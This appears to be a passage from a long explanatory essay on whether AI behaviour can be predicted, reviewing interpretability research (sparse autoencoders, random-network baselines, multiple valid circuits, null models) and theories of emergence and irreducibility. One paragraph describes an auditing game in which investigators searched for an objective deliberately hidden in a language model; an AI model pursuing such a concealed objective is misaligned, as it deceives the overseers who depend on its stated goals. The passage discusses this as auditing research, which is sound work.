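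Using the penalty means assuming that features are sparse. This is plausible for a topic such as DNA, which most texts never mention, but less so for a property such as formality, which could matter at every word and would then be penalised each time. Using TopK also means assuming that a feature with a small coefficient matters little, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe as a conjecture.

The loss does not refer to human concepts. Researchers introduce them afterwards, when they ask what a direction means and expect an answer in a few words. If labellers have to supply a label, they will give one even to a direction that tracks a regularity English has no name for.

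Success with the tool does not confirm these assumptions either. Barez and colleagues point out that methods of this kind can find readable features even where there is no superposition. If a researcher who believes in superposition builds an autoencoder and obtains a dictionary of sensible labels, the result is weaker evidence for her theory than she might think.

A researcher cannot remove the influence of prior theory by using a tool with no theory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a known result in machine learning that no method can in general recover the separate factors behind a set of data without assumptions about how the data are structured. Researchers can only choose assumptions they have some reason to believe and then look for evidence against them.

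Ayonrinde and Jaburi also call explanations value-laden, because an explanation's quality depends on its intended use. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a neural network only "at a given scale of precision", and add that someone also has to choose how to measure precision. The owner of a customer-support agent may be content with a rough signal that rises before most wrongful refusals, while a regulator who wants a guarantee needs an explanation that also covers the rare cases. The choice of $\lambda$ also depends partly on the intended use, since a higher value gives a shorter list to read but leaves more of the activations unexplained.

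Interpretability depends on prior theory, but that doesn't make it hopeless or arbitrary. A thermometer also has theory built into it, and people tested thermometers in freezing and boiling water to confirm that they worked. Interpretability tools need a similar test, on a system for which the right answer is already known.

### Tools tested on known systems

Neuroscientists faced this problem first. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) questioned the popular belief that their field mainly lacked data. They argued that even with enormous datasets, neuroscientists would have no way to judge whether their insights were sufficient or even correct. They took a classical microprocessor as their "model organism" and applied popular methods of analysing brain data to it. Engineers understand such a chip at every level, and researchers can run any experiment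 on it. Engineers can therefore tell when a method gives a misleading picture of the chip, whereas a similar error about a brain region might go unnoticed for decades.

If a label for what a neuron encodes is correct, it should still fit when the data change. This check is weaker than comparing the label with a wiring diagram that explains the language model, but nobody has such a diagram. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) looked at which sentences most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's final layer. Among 164,246 sentences from the question site Quora, those that most strongly activated neuron 221 seemed to share a pattern, but the pattern changed when the researchers used other datasets. According to *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023), the concepts that a neuron seemed to encode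 in different datasets were entirely unrelated, and Bolukbasi and colleagues concluded that none of them captured what the neuron encoded.

A neuron might respond to an odd mixture of sentence length, punctuation and tone. The recipes that activate it most might all be for desserts, and the sports reports that activate it most might all be about injuries. Someone who saw only the recipes would call it a dessert neuron and would have ten examples that seemed to support the label. Labels for sparse autoencoder features can mislead in the same way, since they also come from the passages that produce the strongest response.

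Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing on several datasets to guard against the illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) gives two reasons why the neurons it studies may not be subject to it. First, each neuron promotes one particular next word, a function that should be much the same in any context. Second, the examples came from the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and each set of examples included text from at least two of those datasets. But the paper acknowledges that the illusion could return if a neuron's strongest responses all occur in one kind of text.

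A stricter test uses artificial activations built from features that the researchers have chosen. Korznikov and colleagues generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them, so the activations were linear and sparse, as the theory requires. They also gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and number of active features, neither of which anyone knows for a real model.

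They tried four designs. When all the features were equally common, three of the designs accounted for about 67 per cent of the variation in the activations, which researchers would normally consider a fairly good result. Yet these three found almost none of the 3,200 true features. BatchTopK, for example, closely matched only 3. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The researchers then made some features much more common than others, as they seem to be in real models. All four designs now accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, but TopK found 43 per cent of the features and the others found only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

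This experiment shows that a good reconstruction is weak evidence that the dictionary is right, even when the theory behind it is true. It also gives some support to the view that the trouble lies in particular methods, because one design solved the problem almost completely in the simpler setting. Rare features remain a concern for predicting unusual behaviour, since a model may seldom use the features involved in it.

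### Readable features in random networks

For real models, researchers can run the opposite test on a network that has learnt nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on several open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They then did the same with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, which left them unable to predict text.

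To score the labels, the researchers had a language model describe each feature from examples. They then gave it the description and some passages with certain words marked, and asked it which passages were marked correctly. A good description lets it answer correctly. For the largest model in the study, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were near chance only in the setup where the researchers gave a word different random numbers each time it appeared.

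This last result suggests an explanation. A random network scrambles its input, but it scrambles the same word in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can find a direction that responds to "serendipitous", and a labeller will describe it correctly. That description is true of the text but doesn't describe any computation the network learnt, though a researcher who hoped to find out how the model works could easily think it did.

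Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how many distinct words activated each feature. In random networks, features tended to respond to one or a few words. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as expected if those layers hold more abstract concepts. So the trained networks probably do contain learnt features that the random ones lack, and the usual score doesn't show this because any label that fits a feature scores well.

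The size of the problem varies. Random networks scored relatively poorly among the smallest models in the study, and earlier researchers had found that the scores distinguished random single-layer networks from trained ones. In chess, autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because a useful idea in chess, such as a knight fork, need not be rare or correspond to any single item of the input.

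Korznikov and colleagues did not change the language model but randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one version they fixed the dictionary directions at random values, in another they let the directions move only slightly from their starting values, and in a third they fixed the encoder. If the usual scores depend on what an autoencoder has learnt, these versions should score much worse than a normal one.

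| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well labels fit | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Single features match known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Edits change the intended fact | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row, on editing, is the most troubling because many researchers think the best evidence for a feature comes from intervention, where changing the feature changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. Edits made with the partly random autoencoders worked just as well as edits made with the fully trained one. But every version could still learn something. An encoder can learn when to use a random direction, and with tens of thousands of directions, some will be close to useful ones by luck. The results show that these four scores are not enough to establish that a dictionary is right, but they leave open whether the fully trained one was.

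### Thousands of explanations for one small network

A sparse autoencoder only provides a list of parts. To try to work out the algorithm those parts carry out, researchers use other methods that rely more heavily on interventions. They commonly write of discovering "the circuit" for a behaviour, as if there could be only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively.

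Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the available evidence singles out one value for it. Méloux and colleagues applied the idea to explanations. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, a logical function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two layers of three neurons between its inputs and its output. The table shows two of the many ways to build XOR out of simpler steps.

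| Inputs A, B | "A or B" | "Not both" | First method: are both 1? | "A without B" | "B without A" | Second method: is either 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two methods always give the same output, so testing from outside cannot tell them apart. But because their intermediate steps differ, a researcher who can see every neuron might expect to find out which one the network uses.

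Méloux and colleagues applied the field's own standards. Their first strategy starts by locating a *circuit*, a part of the network that still computes XOR perfectly after the researcher has deleted everything else. The researcher then assigns each neuron in the circuit a logical step that matches its activations on all inputs. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

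Part of this freedom comes from converting a neuron's activation into a logical value. For example, a neuron that adds the two inputs gives 0, 1 or 2. If the researcher counts everything above 0.5 as "true", the neuron computes "A or B". If she sets the threshold at 1.5, it computes "A and B". She chooses the threshold, and the activations are the same in both cases.

The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that behave like its steps when researchers change their activations. In the first method in the table, for example, "not both" is 0 for the inputs 1 and 1, so the output is 0. To test whether a particular neuron holds this step, researchers run the network on 0 and 1, where "not both" is 1, and record the neuron's activation. They then run the network on 1 and 1 with the recorded activation inserted. If the explanation is right, the output should change to 1.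 An explanation's score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is perfect if the network and the algorithm agree after every possible swap of this kind.

This is a demanding test, and a wrong explanation can fail it. Yet Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the neurons with a perfect score, including at least one for each algorithm. By the standards of the field, then, the same network used both algorithms.

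Widening the networks' two inner layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 under the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. Under the first strategy, every network that had an explanation had more than one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions, perhaps because the network had fewer neurons to spare.

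These networks are very far from a language model, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge. XOR has only four possible inputs, which leaves a great deal open about what any neuron is doing, and many of the explanations may differ in ways that would never affect a forecast. The researchers also trained a larger network, though still a small one with a simple task, to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. The problem may disappear at the scale of GPT-4, but anyone who thinks so would have to explain why, since the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

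### Why explanations multiply

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) traces these failures to two causes. *Underspecification* means that many explanations fit the recorded patterns equally well, and it mainly affects methods that look for correlations, including sparse autoencoders. *Overdetermination* means that the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone. This mainly affects methods that intervene on the network.

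Overdetermination can hide a component's role. If two lamps are on in a room and each is bright enough to read by, a person who switches one off and keeps reading might conclude that it played no part. Researchers have likewise disabled seemingly important components in language models and found that the behaviour continued because other components compensated.

The paper works through the simplest possible case. A network receives an input $X$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. Two internal nodes, $A$ and $B$, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. There are four candidate explanations: the output depends on $A$, on $B$, on both, or on neither. To compare them, the paper defines the error of an explanation $e$ as

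$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\,S_e(q)\big)\big]$$

Here $q$ is a question about the network $\mathfrak{C}$, such as "what is the output if someone sets $A$ to 1?", and $\mu$ gives the frequency of each question. $S_e(q)$ is the explanation's answer, and $D$ measures how far it is from the true answer. The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate has the lowest error.

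If we judge explanations only by how well they predict the network's output for each input, "$A$", "$B$" and "both" all have an error of zero. "Neither" has an error of $p$, because it is wrong whenever the input is 1. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help us choose between "$A$" and "$B$", because they are symmetric and equally simple.

Interventions show which explanation is correct. Suppose a researcher sets $B$ to 1 while the input is 0. The network outputs 1, but the explanation "$A$" predicts 0. If a tenth of the questions involve setting $B$ to 1 and the input is 0 half the time, "$A$" has an error of at least 0.05. Setting $A$ to 1 refutes "$B$" in the same way, so only "both" is consistent with the results.

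Researchers can address overdetermination by running more tests on the network, especially tests for which the remaining explanations predict different results. To address underspecification, they can consider only some kinds of explanation, such as simple ones. But that restriction is itself a prior theory, and it needs a justification that doesn't come from the data it helps to interpret. The researcher in the example also already knew which nodes to change, but finding the right interventions in a large network, where a backup mechanism may operate only in certain contexts, is an unsolved problem.

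Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a standard based on interventions. For a pattern of activations to *represent* something, such as a customer's anger, it must meet three conditions. The pattern must carry information about the anger. The model must use that information, so that removing it makes the model perform worse. Inserting the pattern where it does not belong must also be able to make the model treat a calm customer as angry. A correlation can meet the first condition, but testing the other two involves changing the activations, and the results can show that the researcher's interpretation is wrong.

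### Comparing a finding with a null model

The *Dead Salmons* paper is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time reported brain activity related to the people's emotions. The scan contained so many small regions that some were bound to match by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this.

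The paper repeats the demonstration with a BERT model whose weights are entirely random. The authors recorded the model's activations in each layer for 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for patterns that correlated with whether the review was positive. They found some "significant" ones. At the usual threshold, chance alone produces about 30 such findings in every 600 comparisons. A standard correction removes them, and the authors call this the easy case.

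Correcting for multiple comparisons does not solve the problem with probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train to read some property, such as whether a review is positive, from a network's activations. A probe on the random BERT predicted whether reviews were positive better than chance, and the correction does not explain this result. A random network preserves much of its input, as Heap and colleagues also found, so a probe can use traces of words like "awful" to make its prediction.

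A probe that beats guessing therefore doesn't show that the network learnt anything about sentiment. A fairer comparison is with a *null model*, a system known to lack the mechanism in question, such as the same network with random weights. The researcher runs the whole analysis on $B$ random networks and counts how many do at least as well as the trained one:

$$\hat p = \frac{1+\#\{\text{random networks that do as well}\}}{B+1}$$

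If 3 out of 100 random networks match the trained one, this gives 4/101, or about 0.04. The paper applied the test to three kinds of well-known finding, using 100 random networks each time. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. The later layers did show a clear upward trend. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers passed the test.

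The third test was about geography. Earlier researchers had read a place's latitude and longitude from a language model's activations as it processed the place's name, and some took this as a sign that the model had a map of the world. The new analysis kept Pythia-160m's trained word representations but randomised the layers above them. The word representations alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location. This fell to about 38 per cent after the random layers but rose slightly after the trained ones, and by the final layer the difference between the two was far too large to be chance. So the model learns something about geography in its layers, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

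Even the choice of a null model depends on theory. Randomising every weight tests whether training made any difference, while randomising everything except the word representations tests what the later layers add. A finding can pass one test and fail the other, so researchers have to say which they used. Unlike an ordinary prior, this choice is visible to other people, who can easily try a different one because many null models don't require retraining the network.

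The paper also recommends that researchers report how uncertain their explanations are. They can repeat the analysis with different data and random seeds to see how much the result changes. This matters for sparse autoencoders because, according to Barez and colleagues, their training is sensitive to its random starting point. If several explanations fit equally well, researchers should report all of them. Before intervening on the network with two nodes, for example, they should report that either node is sufficient and that the data do not show which one matters.

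### Whether a useful explanation is enough

Some researchers think this search for the one true explanation is a mistake. On the pragmatic view, an explanation only has to help people predict and control a model. Méloux and colleagues mention a precedent from physics. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, and engineers do not worry about which is true.

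This point was central to a dispute about interventions. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that inserting activations can switch on a pathway that is normally dormant, so an experiment can seem to reveal a mechanism the model does not ordinarily use. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that explanations from their method still let people predict and manipulate the model. Méloux and colleagues think both sides made valid points and had different goals.

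The pragmatic view works well if the competing explanations agree about every case that matters, but often they won't. In the network with two nodes, the explanations "$A$" and "$B$" give the same prediction until something damages one of the nodes, and then they give opposite ones. Further training or an unusual prompt could make explanations of a real model diverge in the same way, and people most want an explanation to guide them in these situations. *Dead Salmons*, which is sympathetic to pragmatism, adds that a test of usefulness needs a null model as much as any other test does. For example, someone who judged the autoencoders of Korznikov and colleagues only by whether their edits worked would have had no reason to prefer the trained one to the partly random ones.

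A better way to test usefulness is to hide something in a model and see if people can find it. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues did this in 2025 with a blind auditing game, in which investigators looked for a hidden objective in a language model. The investigators' success is stronger evidence than a dictionary of plausible labels, because the organisers knew the right answer. The investigators didn't know it, so expectation alone would have led them to the wrong objective or to none.

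The organisers of a game like this plant the objective themselves, and one that arises by accident may be harder to find. Investigators would also have to examine models with nothing hidden in them to measure the rate of false alarms. When investigators can talk to a model as well as look inside it, their success may come partly from the conversation.

Some evidence on that last question is discouraging for interpretability. Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which AI agents tried to predict how a model would have behaved in different circumstances. Agents with tools that read the model's activations did no better than agents with only transcripts of its conversations. Another study found that standard tests for tools that describe activations in words can be passed without access to those activations.

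These results concern particular tools and tasks, and other work is more encouraging. Some features from sparse autoencoders do influence models' behaviour, and models can sometimes detect concepts that researchers have inserted into them. But Barez and colleagues say it is still unclear whether current methods can catch the dangerous failures that behavioural tests miss. To be useful for forecasting a model's behaviour, these methods need to predict it better than the transcripts do, since transcripts are much easier to obtain and anyone can read them.

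## What does emergence mean, and does it make behaviour unpredictable?

Kulveit, Hadshar and colleagues gave emergent complexity as their second reason for doubting that people have direct access to AI systems. But scientists and philosophers use "emergent" in several senses. In some, an emergent property is hard to foresee; in one, it makes a system easier to predict; and in others, calling a property emergent mostly means that it surprised someone.

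In its loosest sense, emergence means that a whole has a property its parts lack. The philosopher David Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, objects that this definition would cover file cabinets, decks of cards and any circuit that computes XOR. Most people who use the word seriously therefore add a further condition, but not all the same one.

### New behaviour at larger scales

The physicist P. W. Anderson (1972), in *More Is Different*, accepted that the same fundamental laws govern all ordinary matter, including brains, but denied that anyone could work out everything else from those laws. His simplest example was ammonia, whose atoms form a pyramid with nitrogen at the top and three hydrogens at the base. The nitrogen slips through the base about 30 billion times a second, turning the pyramid inside out. Hydrogen phosphide, which has the same shape and twice the weight, flips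 a tenth as often. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never flips, and living things make each kind of sugar in only one of its two mirror-image forms.

The laws are the same in each case, but a chemist working on sugar can ignore flipping, which makes the larger molecule easier to predict in that respect. The hard part is finding out what can be ignored. Anderson noted that physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance, about 30 years before they explained it. That explanation then helped Josephson discover a further effect, which Anderson thought Josephson would probably have missed without it. Emergence in this sense is a fact about matter. It makes prediction harder until somebody finds the right concepts, and easier afterwards.

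### Behaviour that only a simulation reveals

In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) wanted a definition of emergence exact enough for computer models. He called a system's large-scale state *weakly emergent* if one can derive it from the rules for the system's parts and the outside conditions, but only by simulation, that is, by applying the rules step by step.

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. It runs on a grid of cells that are alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. A pattern of five living cells called the R pentomino grows messily, scattering debris and small travelling patterns called gliders. After 1,103 steps it stops growing and settles into a stable arrangement that fits in an area of 51 by 109 cells. As far as Bedau knew, the only way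 to find this out was to run the game.

Bedau insisted that weak emergence is a fact about the system and has nothing to do with human limits. A being that could calculate at any speed would finish sooner than we would, but it would still have to go through the steps. He conceded, though, that he had not proved that the R pentomino lacks a shortcut. So a claim that something is weakly emergent usually rests on people having looked for a shortcut and failed to find one.

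Chalmers also uses the term "weak emergence" and refers readers to Bedau, but he defines it as behaviour that is *unexpected* given the rules for the parts, which depends on the observer. In an earlier note attached to the same text, he called emergence a psychological property because it depends on what interests an observer and what the observer finds hard to deduce. A pattern could therefore be emergent for a beginner but not for Conway, which Bedau's definition rules out.

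Berenstain argues in *Strengthening Weak Emergence* that Bedau's condition is too broad. A process might produce meaningless static that nobody could derive without running the process, yet few people would call the static emergent. She therefore also requires that the large-scale states have a shorter description. Under her definition, a forecaster can't derive weakly emergent behaviour from the rules without running the process, but can hope to summarise it.

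*Strong* emergence would be a real barrier to prediction. Chalmers defines a strongly emergent phenomenon as one that nobody could deduce, even in principle, from all the facts about the lower level. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case, and he says that patterns in systems like the Game of Life do not qualify. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, says that deep learning does not qualify either. A network's output follows by arithmetic from its weights, the input and the random numbers. Someone who believed that a network was conscious could still predict its text this way, unless the consciousness changed the results of the multiplications, which engineers would consider a hardware fault.

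Butterfield (2011), in *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience*, defines emergent behaviour as behaviour that is novel and robust relative to some comparison class, and argues that such behaviour may or may not be deducible from a theory of the parts. Calling a model's behaviour emergent therefore leaves open whether anyone can predict it.

### What machine-learning researchers mean

Researchers who write about language models mostly use "emergence" in other ways. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) traces the most common use to a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues, in which an ability is emergent if small models lack it, large models have it, and extrapolating from the small models would not have predicted it. Researchers dispute how suddenly such abilities appear.

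This definition combines a difference between models, such as a small one failing at three-digit addition and a large one succeeding, with the question of whether anyone could have predicted the success. The answer to that question depends partly on the measure the forecaster chose and how they extended the curve. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, shows why this combination is odd. If developers had only ever built very large models, nobody could call any ability emergent in this sense, because there would be no small models for comparison, even though the large models would be exactly the same.

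Other researchers call an ability emergent if nobody explicitly trained the model to have it. Krakauer and colleagues mention work that describes numerical understanding, reasoning by analogy and legal reasoning in this way. In this sense, whether an ability is emergent depends more on what the developers intended than on the model itself. Suppose a customer-support agent surprises its owner by answering in Welsh. Someone who had found thousands of Welsh pages in the training text might have expected it. CSET points out that in the older sense, taken from the study of complex systems, *every* ability of a neural network is emergent, because people design only the architecture and the training procedure. Used that way, the label can't help identify which abilities are dangerous or hard to foresee.

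### Emergence as an aid to prediction

Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems, want to reserve the word "emergence" for something more useful. They require at least a *coarse-graining*, which replaces many small-scale variables with a few large-scale ones that still predict what happens. For water, the large-scale variables include temperature and, in fluid dynamics, other bulk quantities such as total mass and pressure. Once an engineer knows these, facts about individual molecules add almost nothing to the forecast, so Krakauer and colleagues say that the large-scale variables "screen off" the details.

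Emergence of this kind makes prediction easier, but a sudden jump or a surprised observer is not enough to establish it. Researchers have to find the large-scale variables, which for a language model means looking inside. Krakauer and colleagues discuss OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Its activations seem to contain a representation of the board. If the network uses that representation to choose its moves, an observer could predict which moves it will treat as legal from the state of the 64 squares and ignore thousands of activations. But Krakauer and colleagues consider the evidence that the representation causes the moves weak, and another study found that the supposed board model was more like a large collection of separate rules of thumb.

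They also divide emergence into two kinds, according to where the complexity comes from. In *knowledge-out* emergence, many simple, nearly identical parts following simple rules produce complicated behaviour. Quartz, for example, produces a voltage under pressure, though nobody designed or trained its atoms to do so. In *knowledge-in* emergence, the system takes in structure from a complicated environment, as organisms, economies and brains do. Trained networks are of this second kind because training adjusts every weight individually, using an enormous body of text that already contains facts, rules and patterns of reasoning.

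This difference affects how one might predict a network. A physicist can average over water molecules because they are much alike, but a language model's weights are not interchangeable, and averaging over them would destroy most of what the model has learnt. Knowledge-in systems can still have simple large-scale descriptions. For example, birds in a flock stay close to their neighbours without crowding them and match their direction, and an observer can describe the flock's coordinated movement without following each bird. But Krakauer and colleagues argue that, for such systems, one has to identify both the local mechanism and the large-scale property before claiming emergence.

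They also consider the possibility that language models have no such description. In the extreme case, a model would have learned the world's regularities one by one, with a separate internal detail for each and no compact model of anything. They cite the Anthropic team that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds. That team remarked that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" seems able to describe the model's mechanisms faithfully. Krakauer and colleagues would say that such a model has abilities without emergence. It would be the worst case for a forecaster, because predicting its behaviour in general would require nearly as much knowledge as the model contains.

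So under their definition, the obstacle that Kulveit and colleagues had in mind still applies, but to models that lack emergence in the strict sense or whose large-scale variables nobody has found yet.

### Havlík's opposing view

Havlík thinks this sort of caution overlooks what neural networks have in common with other complex systems. He argues that their abilities are genuinely emergent, as many phenomena in physics, chemistry and biology are. In a network that recognises cats, each neuron performs a simple operation that engineers understand completely, but the ability to recognise a cat belongs to the whole network. Havlík says there is no analytical way to get from the neurons to the ability or back, and that nobody can work out from the training data exactly what the network will learn. He extends Bedau's idea to training, suggesting that perhaps the only way to find out which abilities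 a network will acquire is to train it.

The suggestion about training is plausible, and it describes what developers now do when they want the details. Havlík supports his other claims less clearly. At several points he moves from saying that nobody can derive an ability from descriptions of single neurons, which is true today, to saying that nobody could do so even in principle. To support the stronger claim, he would need to show that no intermediate description exists, at the level of groups of neurons or steps in an algorithm, and the complexity of the network doesn't show that.

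Havlík also starts from a different picture of a network than Krakauer and colleagues do. He compares the network to a system of many identical constituents that interact nonlinearly, which is close to the knowledge-out picture. The neurons all follow the same kind of formula, but their weights differ. Training put most of the interesting structure into those weights, so the comparison with a gas or a magnet leaves out much of that structure.

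Havlík's example from physics suggests that we can predict a system's behaviour without deriving it from the system's parts. Scientists found working laws relating the pressure, volume and temperature of gases before anyone could explain them in terms of molecules, and Havlík notes that philosophers still argue about whether the explanation is complete. He quotes researchers who hope that the formulas relating a language model's error to its size will turn out to be laws of this type. Even if he is right that nobody can derive a model's abilities from its neurons, they might still be predictable from something else.

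### Two simple rules

Very small systems can illustrate what it means to have or lack a shortcut. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, so a rule is defined by eight outputs, one for each combination. The rule is named after the number these outputs form in binary.

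| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under Rule 90, a cell becomes the exclusive-or (XOR, written $\oplus$) of its two neighbours: 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. After two steps, the cell at position $i$ is

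$$x_i(t+2) = \big(x_{i-2} \oplus x_i\big) \oplus \big(x_i \oplus x_{i+2}\big) = x_{i-2}(t) \oplus x_{i+2}(t)$$

because $x_i$ appears twice and cancels itself. The two-step rule has the same form as the one-step rule, with the neighbours twice as far away. Repeating the argument doubles the distance again, and so for any $k$:

$$x_i(t+2^k) = x_{i-2^k}(t) \oplus x_{i+2^k}(t)$$

A person needs only two cells of the starting row to find one cell after 1,024 steps. Finding one after 1,000 steps takes 64 starting cells, reached in six jumps of 512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 8 steps. Working through every step directly would require updating a million cells.

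Under Rule 30, a cell becomes $x_{i-1} \oplus (x_i \text{ or } x_{i+1})$. The "or" prevents the cancellation, and nobody knows a general shortcut. If the first row has a single 1, the cells directly below it run 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 with no obvious pattern. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram (2019) explains in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* that computing the $n$th of these cells directly takes a number of updates that grows with $n^2$, so doubling $n$ quadruples the work. He offered prizes for settling three questions about this column. One prize, worth $10,000, was for determining whether computing the $n$th cell requires effort at least proportional to $n$, according to Silicon UK's *Stephen Wolfram announces 30000 in prizes in Rule 30 contest*.

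Wolfram calls a system *computationally irreducible* if no method predicts its behaviour with much less work than running it. Rules 30 and 90 look equally simple in the table, so a rule's complexity is a poor guide to whether a shortcut exists. Rule 90 also shows that a system can look irreducible until somebody finds an algebraic shortcut. As with the R pentomino, the failure to find a shortcut for Rule 30 is evidence that none exists, but not proof.

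Someone who has a copy of a language model and knows the exact prompt can simulate the model's response by running the copy, which takes seconds, so irreducibility need not be a problem for them. It is a bigger problem for predicting the result of training, because the simulation takes as much computation as the original training run. Simulating an agent that deals with the outside world also requires every outside influence as an input, including messages that customers have not written yet. Bedau describes this difficulty for open systems in general.

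### Coarser questions

Wolfram has suggested that irreducible systems in nature explain why scientists often fail to model complex phenomena. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld replied that scientists seldom want every detail. They looked for coarse-grained versions of cellular automata, in which one large cell stands for a block of small ones and follows a simple rule of its own.

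*Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) describes the test that a coarse-graining has to pass. Running the original system and then summarising the result must give the same answer as summarising the starting row and then running the coarse rule.

Rule 146 is small enough to check by hand, and it produces irregular patterns from most starting rows. If we group its cells into blocks of three and call a block "full" when all three cells are 1, then a block is full after three steps exactly when it and both of its neighbouring blocks were full at the start. Two adjacent cells can both become 1 only if the four cells above them were 1111 or 1001, and 1001 can't produce a run of three. A run of three 1s therefore requires a run of five in the row above, seven in the row above that and nine in the starting row, which is three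 full blocks.

The coarse rule's behaviour is now trivial to predict. A run of full blocks loses one block at each end every three steps, so a run of 21 disappears within 33 steps, whatever the individual cells around it do.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found such coarse-grainings for automata in all four of Wolfram's classes, which range from rules that quickly settle down to rules with the most complicated behaviour. One of these automata, Rule 110, is irreducible and can carry out any computation given the right starting row, but it became much simpler and predictable at a coarser grain. *Prediction* (2010) compares this with the air in an office. Nobody can forecast the path of one molecule beyond a few collisions, but physics still works because people ask for approximate answers.

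This is a strong reply to the view that irreducibility rules out prediction altogether, but it has limits. Israeli and Goldenfeld point out that a coarse version may itself be irreducible. It may also be no simpler than the original. For example, keeping only every second cell and every second step of Rule 90 gives Rule 90 again. And a coarse description may leave out what someone wants to know. Full blocks in Rule 146 are perfectly predictable, but that doesn't help someone who cares about the irregular patterns between them. Similarly, the owner of the support agent might find that the average length of its replies follows a simple law, when she wanted to know which refunds it will refuse.

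Someone also has to find the coarse description, which *From "More Is Different" to Algorithmic Emergence* (preprint, July 2026) argues is the hard part. Under its definition, emergence is relative to an agent and occurs when that agent discovers, by observation, a short predictive model that it could not have derived from the small-scale rules alone. On this account, a network could have a simple description that human researchers cannot derive but might still find through experiments.

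### What Rice's theorem covers

Computer science has results that look more final. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Behaviour here means what a program computes, so the theorem doesn't cover facts about the code, such as its length.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Suppose there were a perfect checker for the property "never issues a refund above £100". Take any program $P$ and write a new one that first runs $P$ and then, if $P$ stops, issues a refund of £500. The new program breaks the rule exactly when $P$ stops. The checker could therefore be used to determine whether any program stops, which Turing showed to be impossible.

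Bedau draws a similar conclusion about the Game of Life. Its patterns can form a working computer, so whether a starting pattern will settle down is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question for every pattern. Many individual cases may still be easy, and people did find out whether the R pentomino settles down.

The theorem does not apply to a single pass through a neural network. The network has a fixed number of layers and performs a fixed number of operations for an input of a given length, so it always stops. It also accepts only a finite number of prompts, because the vocabulary and the maximum length are finite. In principle, one could check any property of the outputs by trying every prompt, and only the enormous number of prompts makes this impractical.

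Rice's theorem does apply if a model can keep writing text, reading it back and storing notes in an unlimited memory, since such a system could run any program. Real systems have finite memories and limits on how long they run, so their behaviour is decidable in principle too, but the number of possible states is so large that this helps little in practice.

### How hard it is to verify a network

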